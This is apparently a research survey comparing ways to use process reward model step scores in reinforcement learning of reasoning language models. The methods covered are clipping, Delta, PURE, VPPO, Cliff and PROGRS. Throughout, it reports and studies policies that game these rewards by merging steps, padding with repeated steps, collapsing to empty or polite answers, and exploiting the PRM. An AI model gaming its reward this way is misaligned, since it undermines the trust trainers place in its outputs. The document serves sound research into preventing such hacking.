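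Kostrikov and colleagues addressed the problem by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of leaving it at zero by default. In training for reasoning, the success reward partly serves this purpose by making a correct ending worth 5 points. A wrong ending is still worth zero, which can be more than the policy's expected return from continuing.

### How Delta and Clip-Delta change the bias

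Delta and Clip-Delta stop the penalty from growing with the number of steps, because the later terms cancel. The table compares the average process return of a whole solution for the same p and d, assuming the first step scores 0.9 on average.

| Sound steps | Clip | Delta | Clip-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.12 | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| 10 | −0.30 | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| 40 | −1.20 | 0.90 | −0.03 |

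The remaining effect comes from the last step, which gets no process reward under either method. Delta therefore still encourages delaying the ending, while Clip-Delta slightly favours stopping because any step except the last can be penalised. The gain from stopping averages only 0.03 here and doesn't depend on how many steps would have followed.

Under Delta, one-step solutions lose the 0.9 that longer solutions get, which strongly encourages the policy to write at least two steps. Under Clip-Delta, a one-step solution always has a process reward of exactly zero, regardless of its PRM score. If the policy puts everything into one step, training goes back to using only the success reward.

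### Fewer steps need not mean fewer words

The clipped penalties apply per step rather than per token, so the policy can reduce them by writing the same solution with fewer step breaks, which is called step merging. The PRM scores the prefix ending at each step, so if the policy joins steps 3 and 4, the PRM still scores the text up to the end of step 4 but no longer scores the text up to the end of step 3. If scores depended only on the words and not on the step breaks, merging could never lower the sum of clipped rewards, because it would only remove terms that are zero or negative.

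For example, suppose five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, with η = 0.5. Only step 3 scores below η, so the total penalty is 0.3. If the policy merges steps 3 and 4, the low score disappears and the penalty drops to zero. Merging also helps solutions that never recover from a mistake. Five steps that each score 0.1 receive a total penalty of 2.0, while the same text written as one step with the same score receives a penalty of 0.4.

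Real PRMs' scores depend on where the step breaks fall, and a long merged step may get a lower score because it looks unlike the steps in the PRM's training data. Merging steps is still easy for the policy to learn. It changes only a few tokens per solution, so the KL penalty may do little to prevent it.

A policy that merges steps may keep the same accuracy and length in tokens, but the PRM can no longer identify which part of a solution went wrong.

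### Training runs that ended with one step or none

Nobody appears to have measured how the clip affects solution length. Gao and colleagues plotted length and step count for their runs with the success reward, an outcome reward model and raw step scores, but not for their runs with the clip. The clip hardly changed greedy accuracy, so any shortening did little harm to the one model they tested. But other reward formulas have produced very short solutions, and some share the clip's weakness.

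*Stop Summation* describes a run in which the policy learned to write each solution as a single, very long step. This happened because the baseline subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step. If two responses both earn 0.6 in total and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a three-step response keeps 0.3 and a six-step response keeps nothing. The code split solutions at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. One response sets up coordinates, computes a midpoint and applies the distance formula to find the median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It arrives at √545 instead of the correct answer, 30. Because the response contains no blank lines, the PRM gives all of this work a single score.

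Rahman and colleagues saw the same collapse with a different formula. In training, the policy packed whole solutions into one pair of step tags. Each step earned +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, so any fully correct solution added up to 1. But the algorithm then normalised these rewards over all steps of all solutions to a problem, which can favour solutions with fewer steps. For example, if a correct one-step solution earns 1 and a correct four-step solution earns 0.25 per step, the average over the five steps is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The single step then gets an advantage of +2, while the four steps get −0.5 each, or −2 in total.

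Whether step counts rose or fell depended on the reward formula. With the same kind of PRM and policy, rewarding the fraction of correct steps caused the opposite problem, step inflation. The policy's solution to one question grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 by training step 270.

Step-level baselines caused both collapses to one step, but clipping doesn't need such baselines. Rewards based on the lowest step score are a closer comparison because, as with clipping, adding a step at the end of a solution can't raise the reward. Policies trained on an approximate minimum have collapsed several times, in different ways.

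When *Stop Summation* trained on the minimum step score with no success reward, the policy eventually wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The paper's explanation is that the PRM scores a step without information about whether anything follows it, so a harmless opening gets a good score. Adding a success reward on a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse in those runs.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used the same training method to compare PRMs that differed in their labels. All three runs below started from Qwen2.5-7B and had no success reward.

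- With a PRM trained on human labels, the policy collapsed after about 30 updates and wrote empty or nearly empty answers.
- With a PRM trained without human labels, it collapsed after about 100 updates. It wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For the equation |2n − 7| = 3, it named the two cases to consider and solved neither. The PRM scored that step 0.99.
- With a PRM trained on labels that the second PRM had produced, the policy wrote complete solutions as one long step.

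The last run is the clearest example of step merging. In one printed solution, the model finds the largest whole number n for which 1/3 + n/7 is less than 1. It gets the right answer, 4, and checks that 5 is too large, all in one paragraph, even though the prompt asked for blank lines between steps. The last two PRMs were trained with different procedures but led to similar behaviour, so the paper attributes the type of collapse mainly to the pattern in the labels.

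The clip would have given all three kinds of answer a good process reward. The PRM trained on human labels scored empty answers at about 0.65. That is above a threshold of 0.5, so the clip would have given them zero, its highest possible reward. Only the success reward would have counted against the three kinds of answer.

It is uncertain how well answer checking would have prevented collapse. The clipped runs of Gao and colleagues, which checked answers on every problem, stayed stable. Results vary when answers are checked on only a tenth of the problems. This helped in *Stop Summation*, but *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* still reports collapses, including one model that collapsed earlier with the success reward than without it. Two Qwen2.5-Math models trained with no success reward, using the PRM built without human labels, finished with no sign of collapse, so collapse isn't inevitable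 without that reward.

### What happens when every extra step costs something

In *Beyond Token Length*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) deliberately penalised steps to shorten the output of two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model known for long solutions. Their study is the best available evidence on combining a per-step penalty with a success reward. They used GRPO without a PRM. For each problem, they sampled four responses and found the correct one with the fewest paragraphs. Each response earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.01 for every paragraph beyond the number in that response.

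Their penalty is similar in size to the clip's. On a scale where a correct answer earns 1, the average loss of 0.03 per sound step in the first example becomes 0.006, and the loss of 0.08 on hard problems becomes 0.016. But the clip's penalties vary from step to step, and a policy can avoid some of them by writing better steps, so the two may not have the same effect.

Early in training, the number of paragraphs fell while each paragraph grew only slightly, so the total length fell. Later, paragraphs grew much longer as the model began to merge steps, their number levelled off, and the total length stopped falling. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend stopping training when the total length no longer falls.

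Penalties from 0.0001 to 0.01 per paragraph led to similar final lengths. At 0.1, the model learned to merge steps earlier, before it had removed the redundant ones, and its final output was longer. Raising η or α to shorten solutions could lengthen them in the same way.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show how much redundant text there was to remove:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
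|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 4,053 | 1,353 |
| GSM8K | 85.6 | 89.0 | 508 | 344 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.0 | 51.5 | 8,195 | 3,925 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 14,839 | 4,502 |

The loss on AIME is one problem out of 30, so accuracy held up under large cuts. However, the method included two safeguards that the clip lacks.

One safeguard is that a wrong answer never gains from having fewer paragraphs than the shortest correct one. Without this rule, accuracy was 33.3% on AIME and 88.0% on MATH500. The other is that training skips a problem when every sampled response is wrong. Without it, accuracy fell to 36.7% on AIME and 78.4% on MATH500. When all the answers are wrong, only the step penalties differ, so an update can only teach the model to write fewer steps. The same applies to clipping with GRPO on problems the policy never solves, except that its penalties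 also carry some information about step quality. Skipping groups with no correct answer would be easy to copy, but it would also discard that information.

Wu and colleagues also tried penalising tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 fell to 64.2%, with responses averaging 598 tokens. At 0.001 per token, this penalty was larger than the paragraph penalty for any paragraph of more than ten tokens. The result is therefore not strong evidence for penalising steps instead of tokens, because the two penalties differed in strength as well as unit.

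### Why negative rewards sometimes lengthen solutions

Two other studies found that negative rewards make solutions longer, which seems to contradict this, but they penalised whole answers rather than steps.

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained models only on correct responses or only on incorrect ones. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 produced shorter responses when training only reinforced correct ones and longer responses when it only discouraged incorrect ones. They argue that discouraging a wrong solution makes its tokens less likely without pointing to a shorter alternative, so the model explores longer chains of reasoning.

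Their negative samples differ from negative rewards under the clip. Some solutions with negative rewards still have a positive advantage, even among wrong ones, so training with the clip reinforces some solutions and discourages others, as usual.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for longer outputs in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5 at the end. As training reduced the loss, responses grew longer.

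The explanation lies in how PPO spreads a reward over tokens. A parameter λ controls how far back a reward reaches. At the common value of 0.95, a final reward mostly affects about the last 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 tokens. PPO then averages the loss over all T tokens of the response. The average effect of a final reward R is roughly

R / (T · (1 − λ))

which shrinks as the response grows. A long wrong answer gets a weaker push per token than a short one, so training discourages it less. At λ = 1, the final reward reaches every token in full and this dilution disappears.

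The clip adds a new penalty at each step, so extra steps don't dilute it. Suppose steps average m tokens, so that K steps take K · m tokens. Leaving out the value function, the average penalty per token at λ < 1 is

(K · p · d) / (K · m · (1 − λ)) = p · d / (m · (1 − λ))

The number of steps cancels out of the average penalty per token, which still depends on the length of each step. When p · d is 0.03, a 300-token solution in ten steps of 30 tokens has an average penalty of 0.02 per token, while the same 300 tokens in four steps of 75 have an average penalty of 0.008. In this simplified case, the clip favours long steps rather than short solutions as such, and the policy can get longer steps by merging them.

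At λ = 1, each token carries the penalties of its own step and all later ones, so the average penalty per token grows with the number of steps, from 0.075 for four steps to 0.165 for ten. At lower λ, the value function restores some of this pressure towards shorter solutions, because it learns to predict the remaining penalties, which a solution avoids by ending early. How much the clip shortens solutions may therefore depend on λ, which Gao and colleagues don't report.

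On problems the policy can't solve, the dilution of a negative final reward favours longer answers, while the clip's penalties favour shorter ones. The formulas alone don't show which effect is stronger. Gao and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of 0, not a negative one, but subtracting a baseline can still make the final signal negative.

### When shorter is better

Shorter solutions are better when the removed text didn't help solve the problem. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote a lot of such text, as the cuts on MATH500 show. Correct answers also tend to be shorter. Fatemi and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter distilled model used 3,204 tokens on average for correct answers on MATH500 and 10,436 for incorrect ones. Much of that gap may come from difficulty, since hard problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, so it doesn't show that shortening a given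 answer would make it correct.

The models that Gao and colleagues trained wrote solutions with fewer unneeded steps. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct used three steps to solve the baseball-card problem printed in their paper, so pressure to remove steps could quickly cut reasoning that the solution needs.

Steps that check earlier work are the most likely to be lost. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 classify the sentences that their 7-billion-parameter model wrote before and after training. After training, verifying earlier work and exploring alternatives each made up a smaller share of the sentences, while calculations and key reasoning steps made up a larger share. Accuracy on MATH500 did not fall, but the model was already above 90% there.

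The clip penalises checking lightly when the policy verifies sound work, but heavily when it searches for an error it has made. A check that loses 0.03 on average is worth writing if it raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.6 percentage points, which a useful check should easily do. After a mistake, however, the PRM may keep giving low scores until the policy has fixed it. Three checking steps that each score 0.1 lose 1.2 in total at η = 0.5, so together they have to raise the chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points.

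### A test for length bias and step merging

Some of the bias is measurable before training, from the same labelled steps that one needs for setting the threshold.

1. For each level of difficulty, find the share of sound steps below η and their average shortfall. Multiply the two, then multiply by the process weight and divide by the success weight. The result is the gain in accuracy that an extra step needs to pay for itself.
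2. Merge adjacent steps in some correct solutions by removing the breaks, and leave the words alone. Score both versions. If the merged version has a higher clipped sum, the policy has a reason to merge.
3. Score an empty answer, a polite phrase and the first step of a real solution on its own. Compare their total rewards with the average total of full attempts at each difficulty. If the short answers win on hard problems, η or α is too high.

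The rest needs training runs. A reasonable set is one run with only the success reward, three with the clip at a low, middle and high η, and one with Clip-Delta at the middle η. Everything else, including α and λ, should stay the same. Every few hundred updates, each run's policy generates several solutions to each problem in a fixed held-out set. The problems are grouped by how often the policy solved them before training. The measurements for each group are the number of steps and tokens, tokens per step, accuracy, and the share of solutions with one step or none. Correct and wrong solutions need separate averages, because the clip may shorten only the wrong ones.

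Compared with the run that used only the success reward, the patterns to look for are these:

| Steps | Tokens | Accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | About the same | About the same | Step merging |
| Fewer | Fewer | The same at every difficulty | Removal of redundant work |
| Fewer | Fewer | Lower on hard problems | Loss of needed steps or checks |
| One or none | Almost none | Close to zero | Collapse to empty answers |

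Varying η makes the test more convincing. A higher threshold penalises more sound steps, and each more heavily, so the gap in step count should widen as η rises. Among correct solutions, the gap should nearly vanish at a threshold that no sound step falls below. If the gap is the same at every η, something else is shortening the solutions. Clip-Delta is a further check because its penalty doesn't grow with the number of steps. If solutions lose steps with the clip but not with Clip-Delta, the accumulated penalties are the likely cause.

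Average lengths can mislead when two runs solve different problems. If the clip helps the policy solve a few more hard problems, its correct solutions can be longer on average even if the clip shortened the solution to every problem that both runs solve. A better comparison uses only these shared problems and takes the difference in step count on each one. If these differences have a standard deviation of 3 steps, 500 shared problems give a standard error of about 0.13 steps. That is precise enough to detect a difference of half a step between two trained models, but separating the effect of the clip from ordinary variation between runs still takes two or three seeds per setting.

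If the test shows that the model is merging steps, lowering η or α reduces the incentive to do so. Another option is to split solutions at sentence ends, so that removing blank lines no longer reduces the number of steps. The PRM then needs training on steps of that size, and the penalties need recalibrating because there are more steps to penalise. When Wu and colleagues split solutions more finely, using their own penalty, solutions became even shorter, but accuracy usually fell.

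## When to replace the clip with another use of step scores

A sum of step scores grows with the number of steps, and the clip is one of several ways to fix this. The simplest is to leave step scores out of training. Others replace the sum with an average or a minimum, or use the scores only to find the first mistake. Gao and colleagues compared the clip with rewarding only checked answers in training, and with averaging on padded solutions. Nobody appears to have compared it with the later methods, which use a minimum, the first mistake or a centred average. The choice between those methods and the clip therefore has to rest on how each one works and how it performed against rewarding only checked answers.

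### Leaving step scores out

DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without a PRM, and its 2025 report on the model lists PRMs among the approaches that did not work. It gives these reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
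- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the training process.

The report still considers PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but not worth the added computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

The clip addresses only one kind of reward hacking, and training with it still requires step boundaries and reliable labels. A reward based only on checking the final answer is therefore a sensible default when every training problem has a known answer.

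Step scores are most useful where checking answers provides little or no training signal. With GRPO, if every solution in a group is wrong, every token gets an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the hardest problems. Problems without known answers provide no such signal at all.

### Why averaging and per-step penalties fail the probes

Length normalisation divides each step score by the number of steps K:

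rₖ = xₖ / K

The process rewards then add up to the average step score. A correct solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has an average of 0.8. Adding three nonsense steps that score 0.15 each lowers the average to 0.475, and repeating the middle step leaves it at 0.8. But if a restatement of the answer scores 0.95, adding three restatements raises the average to 0.875, and adding thirty raises it to 0.94. This matches Gao and colleagues' probes, in which normalisation failed only when they repeated the last sentence.

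Padding a solution with extra steps does much less harm when step scores are averaged than when they are summed, because an average can't exceed the highest step score. With weights of 1 and 5, no amount of padding could make a wrong solution outrank a correct one.

If the average step score gets too much weight, a wrong solution can earn more reward than a correct one. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier method whose reward is 0.8 times the average step score plus 0.2 times the success reward. Under this method, a wrong solution that averages 0.9 earns 0.72, while a correct one that averages 0.6 earns 0.68. The method scored 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than GRPO with checked answers on all three of their models.

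A length penalty charges for each step. Gao and colleagues describe the charge as constant, which would make the reward xₖ − c. This is the clip's subtraction without its cap, so repeating high-scoring steps would still pay. The formula they print is different:

rₖ = xₖ − k · c

The length penalty subtracts c · k from the score of the step at position k. Adding a step with score x to a solution of K steps therefore changes the sum by x − (K + 1) · c, which eventually turns negative, but sometimes only after many steps. With c = 0.01, repeated steps that score 0.9 raise the sum until the solution has about 90 steps. Padding a three-step solution to that length adds 37 points, compared with 5 for a correct answer. Nonsense steps that score 0.15 raise the sum until about step 15. In the published probes, the length penalty failed on all three kinds of padding.

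A larger c would stop this but would also punish sound steps, because the penalty grows with a step's position regardless of whether the step helped. To keep a fourth step that scores 0.9 from adding reward, c has to be at least 0.225. At that value, a sound fifth step that scores 0.95 gets a net reward of −0.175, and a sound tenth step with the same score gets −1.3.

### PURE: the lowest score instead of the sum

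*Stop Summation* calls its method PURE, for process supervised reinforcement learning. When people use PRMs to choose among finished solutions, they often score each solution by its lowest step score. PURE applies the same rule in training. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets that score as its return, and every later step gets zero. The earlier steps share the low score because they led to the bad step, and the later ones get zero because they can't change the minimum.

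The implementation needs only a change to the step rewards:

1. Score each step as usual.
2. Give each step a weight that is larger the lower its score, with the weights adding up to 1.
3. Multiply each score by its weight.
4. Sum the results from each point to the end, as with any other process reward.

The second and third operations amount to

rₖ = xₖ · exp(−xₖ / T) / ( exp(−x₁ / T) + … + exp(−x_K / T) )

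This weighting is a softmax, and the temperature T controls how sharply it favours the lowest score. As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the other rewards go to zero, which gives the return described above. At higher temperatures, the total is an average that gives lower scores more weight.

The main runs used T = 0.1. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1.0. However, the results for 0.1 are identical to the main table's results for a run with a different reward, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

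In a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number, the first three steps are planning, and the solution goes wrong at step 5. Summing the scores gives the first step a return of 2.54, so training would make the planning more likely even though the answer is wrong. The softmax weighting gives all nine steps a negative return, and step 5 has the lowest, at −0.32.

In these experiments, training with summed rewards collapsed by step 25, while training with the minimum form stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run. In the last column, all the problems had step scores and a tenth also had checked answers.

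| Model | Before training (%) | Checked answers only (%) | Minimum form only (%) | Minimum form with some checked answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with the minimum form alone worked about as well as training with checked answers, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps.

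The 53.3% average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B overstates the benefit of the combination. Most of the gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the combined run scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three runs average between 45.3% and 46.0%. The evidence for the combination is stronger on the other two models, where it still leads checked answers by about 3.5 points each without AMC23.

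Choosing the best checkpoint also hides later reward hacking. With step scores alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to exploit the PRM at training step 270, when the process reward rose and accuracy fell sharply. This happened in every run without checked answers.

Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented that failure but not others. With doubled process rewards, training of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365, four steps after the first long, highly repetitive solutions with correct final answers appeared. The answer check rewarded these solutions, and the PRM did not score the repetition as bad. Counting them as wrong hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

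### VPPO: reward the steps before the first mistake

Liu and colleagues introduced Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO) in January 2026. It uses the PRM only when the final answer is wrong, to find the first mistake, and it never adds up step scores.

1. Check the final answer. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 on its last token.
2. If the answer is wrong, find the first step that scores below 0.8.
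3. Put a reward of 0.5 on the last token of the sound part, or slightly before it.
4. Give no reward for anything after that point.

The argument for replacing the clip with another use of step scores is that wrong solutions often start well. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. In another test, the model was given the correct beginnings of wrong solutions to 30 problems from the 2025 AIME and continued from each one 32 times. For eight of the problems, at least one continuation succeeded although all 32 attempts from scratch had failed. This comparison favors the continuations, because a problem with 32 failed attempts could supply up to 32 correct beginnings, and so up to 1,024 continuations.

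Placing the boundary too late does more harm than placing it too early, because training then rewards a mistake instead of leaving some good steps unrewarded. With a threshold of 0.8, the PRM placed the boundary at the right step in 63.2% of 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench, too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%. It found no error in the remaining 4.5%, and VPPO gives no reward in such cases. A threshold of 0.5 was almost as accurate overall but put the boundary too late twice as often.

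Rewarding the whole sound part brought back a form of padding. The policy learned to split its work into many small steps so that more of the text came before the first low score. A corrected version withholds the reward from the end of the sound part, over a span with as many tokens as the prompt. With this correction, one algebra problem took 4 steps instead of 26, and average accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.4% to 35.4%.

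The results below are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. VPPO doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the fairest baseline is GRPO without that division.

| Model | GRPO (%) | GRPO without the division (%) | VPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

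VPPO beat the fairer baseline on all three models, but only by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Varying the reward for sound steps between 0.3 and 0.7 had little effect. Raising it to 0.9, nearly the reward for a correct answer, lowered accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base to 33.0%, below both baselines.

Unlike plain GRPO, VPPO can learn from a group in which every solution is wrong, because the tokens before and after the first mistake still get different advantages. Running the PRM made each training step only about 1.1 times as long.

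### Cliff: a language model finds the mistake

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) applies nearly the same idea without a PRM, using a general language model as a teacher. The teacher first solves the problem. If its answer passes the automatic check, it compares each of the policy's solutions with its own and identifies the first sentence that contains a real error. If its answer is wrong, training falls back to GRPO for that problem.

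Cliff then starts from GRPO's two advantages, A⁺ for correct solutions and A⁻ for wrong ones, and assigns:

- A⁺ − b to every token of a correct solution;
- λ · A⁺ − b to the tokens before the first mistake in a wrong solution;
- A⁻ − b to the tokens from the mistake onwards.

The offset b makes the average over all tokens in the group zero. The parameter λ sets how strongly training rewards the sound part of a wrong solution. The main experiments set λ to zero, so sound steps get no bonus but avoid most of the penalty for the wrong answer.

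With an unnamed frontier model as teacher, Cliff raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks to 65.66%, compared with 61.68% for GRPO. Much of this gain comes from locating the mistake, since accuracy was 62.37% when the same teacher only judged whole solutions as right or wrong. Accuracy also rose with weaker teachers, to 64.62% with Qwen3-32B and 63.70% with Gemma3-27B. The gain on programming problems was smaller, from 24.20% to 25.96%. For Phi-4-Mini, the frontier teacher's whole-solution judgments did as well as Cliff on programming.

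Han and colleagues also worked out when Cliff might reward length for its own sake. They give two conditions for avoiding this:

- *Any correct solution has a higher total advantage than any wrong one.* For this it is enough that λ is smaller than the average length of correct solutions divided by the length limit, which was about 0.3 in their runs.
- *A wrong solution can't raise its total by lengthening its sound part.* This requires λ · A⁺ to be no larger than b. Since b was only about 0.05, λ has to be close to zero.

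They also count any solution that reaches the length limit as wrong from its first token. Otherwise, nearly all of a solution that rambled without making an error would count as sound.

The experimental results match the analysis. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lengthened solutions from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and lowered accuracy from 65.66% to 63.98%. But the analysis assumes that b is positive. If mistakes occur halfway through wrong solutions and correct solutions are less than half as long as wrong ones, b is negative, and the correct part of a wrong solution gets a positive advantage even at λ = 0.

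The teacher is also instructed to flag repetition or gibberish as a mistake, but never to flag a step just for being unnecessary or verbose. Cliff can therefore catch a solution that has degenerated into loops while letting a few unnecessary steps pass.

### PROGRS: compare wrong solutions with one another

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the average but changes what training compares it with. Its method, PROGRS, starts from the observation that PRMs often give high scores to fluent solutions with wrong answers. A bonus for high scores would then reinforce wrong solutions as a group. PROGRS prevents this in four stages:

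1. Split the solution into windows of three steps and average the step scores in each.
2. Lower the result for windows where the scores vary a lot, then average over all windows. This gives one score for the solution.
3. If the answer is wrong, subtract the average score of all wrong solutions to the same problem. If it is right, leave the score alone.
4. Add a multiple of the result to the usual advantage for correctness.

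The third stage, centring, subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions in a group from each wrong solution's score. In one example, a wrong solution scores 0.736 and the average is 0.643, so its bonus shrinks to 0.093. Wrong solutions can still receive different bonuses, but the bonuses in each group add up to zero.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PROGRS with 8 solutions per problem reached 74.9% on MATH-500. Training on checked answers alone reached 69.7% with 16 solutions and 68.4% with 8. Removing the centring lowered PROGRS to 67.8%, below both answer-only results, while removing the penalty for varying scores lowered it to 71.8%. The centring therefore appears to account for most of the gain, which supports the view that the PRM was overrating wrong solutions.

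The gains were less consistent on a 7-billion-parameter model, where PROGRS was best on only three of six benchmarks. It scored 81.5% on MATH-500, against 77.3% for the better of the runs with checked answers, but 57.0% on AMC 2023, against 66.0%.

PROGRS does not centre the scores of correct solutions, so repeating high-scoring steps can still raise their average. The gain is bounded, as with length normalisation. PROGRS also gives each solution a single number, so every token in the solution gets the same advantage, regardless of where a mistake occurs.

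### One wrong solution under three rules

For example, a four-step solution has a wrong final answer. Steps 1 and 2 are sound, step 3 contains the mistake, and step 4 follows correctly from step 3. The clip threshold is 0.5.

The minimum form works only if poor steps have negative scores, as they did with the PRM in *Stop Summation*. If scores ranged from 0 to 1, the mistake here would have a return of 0.2, higher than the zero return of the harmless step after it. The example therefore subtracts 0.5 from each score first. The returns exclude the success reward and the process weight, and the VPPO column rewards the whole sound part.

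| Step | Score | Clip | Minimum form | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sound | 0.95 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2, sound | 0.85 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3, wrong | 0.20 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4, follows from step 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clip and the minimum form give the same return when exactly one step scores below the threshold, and differ otherwise. If step 4 also scored 0.2, the first step's return would be −0.6 under the clip but still −0.3 under the minimum form. If every step scored above 0.5, the clip would give a return of zero, while the minimum form would give a positive return equal to the smallest margin above 0.5.

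Suppose a group has four correct solutions without penalties and four wrong ones like this, all with steps of equal length. The success reward is 1, and the process weight is 0.2, as Gao and colleagues used. Once the baseline is subtracted, the clip gives steps 1 to 3 an advantage of −0.53 and step 4 an advantage of −0.47, so training discourages the sound steps as much as the mistake. Clip-Delta would give step 3 a lower advantage than the other steps, but only by 0.06.

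VPPO gives steps 1 and 2 an advantage of −0.125 and steps 3 and 4 an advantage of −0.625. Cliff with λ = 0 gives −0.25 and −1.25, the same pattern at twice the scale. Both apply most of the penalty to the text from the mistake onwards.

If the policy repeats step 2 before making its mistake, the clipped total and the exact minimum stay the same, but the softmax total rises slightly. At T = 0.1, a hundred repeats raise it from −0.29 to −0.21 because they take some of the weight away from the wrong step.

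The advantages that first-error rules assign depend on how often the policy succeeds. If only one of eight solutions is correct, VPPO gives the sound part of a wrong solution an advantage of about +0.16, so it reinforces any repetition there. This may be why the policy inflated its steps. Cliff with λ = 0 gives the sound part an advantage of about −0.17.

If a correct solution contains meaningless steps that each score 0.15, the clip penalizes each one by 0.35. The minimum form penalizes only the worst step, so further steps with the same score add no penalty. VPPO doesn't use the PRM on correct solutions, so it doesn't penalize these steps at all.

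**Long correct solutions.** Suppose again that a sound step has a 10% chance of falling 0.3 short of the threshold, with a score of 0.2, and otherwise scores 0.9. The average process return of a correct solution is then:

| Sound steps | Clip | Minimum form | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.30 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 40 | −1.20 | −0.29 | 0 |

The minimum form still has a length bias. Going from 4 to 10 steps lowers the reward by about 0.22, slightly more than the 0.18 under the clip, because the chance of at least one low score rises quickly. Beyond 10 steps, the reduction levels off, while under the clip it keeps growing. VPPO has no length bias among correct solutions, since they all get the same reward.

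### Which conditions favour which method

The choice depends first on how many training problems have known answers. If only a small share do, the minimum form has the best evidence, and those known answers are important for keeping it stable. VPPO and PROGRS need to know which solutions are wrong, so they can't use problems without known answers. Cliff can, if the teacher is strong enough. When Han and colleagues stopped checking the teacher's own solutions, accuracy with the frontier teacher fell only from 65.66% to 64.90%. With the two weaker teachers, it fell to between 62% and 63%.

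If every problem has a known answer, the choice then depends on how often the policy fails. On problems it usually solves, checked answers already provide a good signal and step scores add little. On problems it mostly fails after a good start, VPPO is better, because the clip would discourage the good start along with the mistake. VPPO needs a PRM that can locate first errors, which one can test on ProcessBench before training. Where no suitable PRM exists, as in programming, Cliff is an alternative for anyone who can afford to have a large model read the policy's solutions.

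PROGRS suits a PRM that ranks solutions well but scores wrong ones too high. If the PRM adds 0.2 to the score of every wrong solution, centring removes the whole error. The same error would push many wrong steps above the clip's threshold and make VPPO place the first mistake too late.

The clip is most useful when the policy reaches correct answers but fills its solutions with meaningless steps. VPPO doesn't penalize these steps, and the minimum form penalizes only one of them. For the clip to work well, the PRM has to score meaningless steps clearly below sound ones, and solutions should be short enough that occasional low scores for sound steps don't add up to a large penalty. Clip-Delta is safer for longer solutions because its penalty doesn't accumulate.

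Any of these methods needs extra care when the policy corrects its own mistakes. The clip penalizes every low-scoring step until the policy has repaired the mistake, and under the minimum form the lowest score still counts after a successful repair. VPPO doesn't penalize a corrected mistake if the final answer is right, but if the answer is wrong for some other reason, it gives no credit for anything after the corrected mistake. Cliff instructs the teacher to ignore failed attempts that the policy later corrects, so it is the best fit for long solutions with a lot of backtracking.
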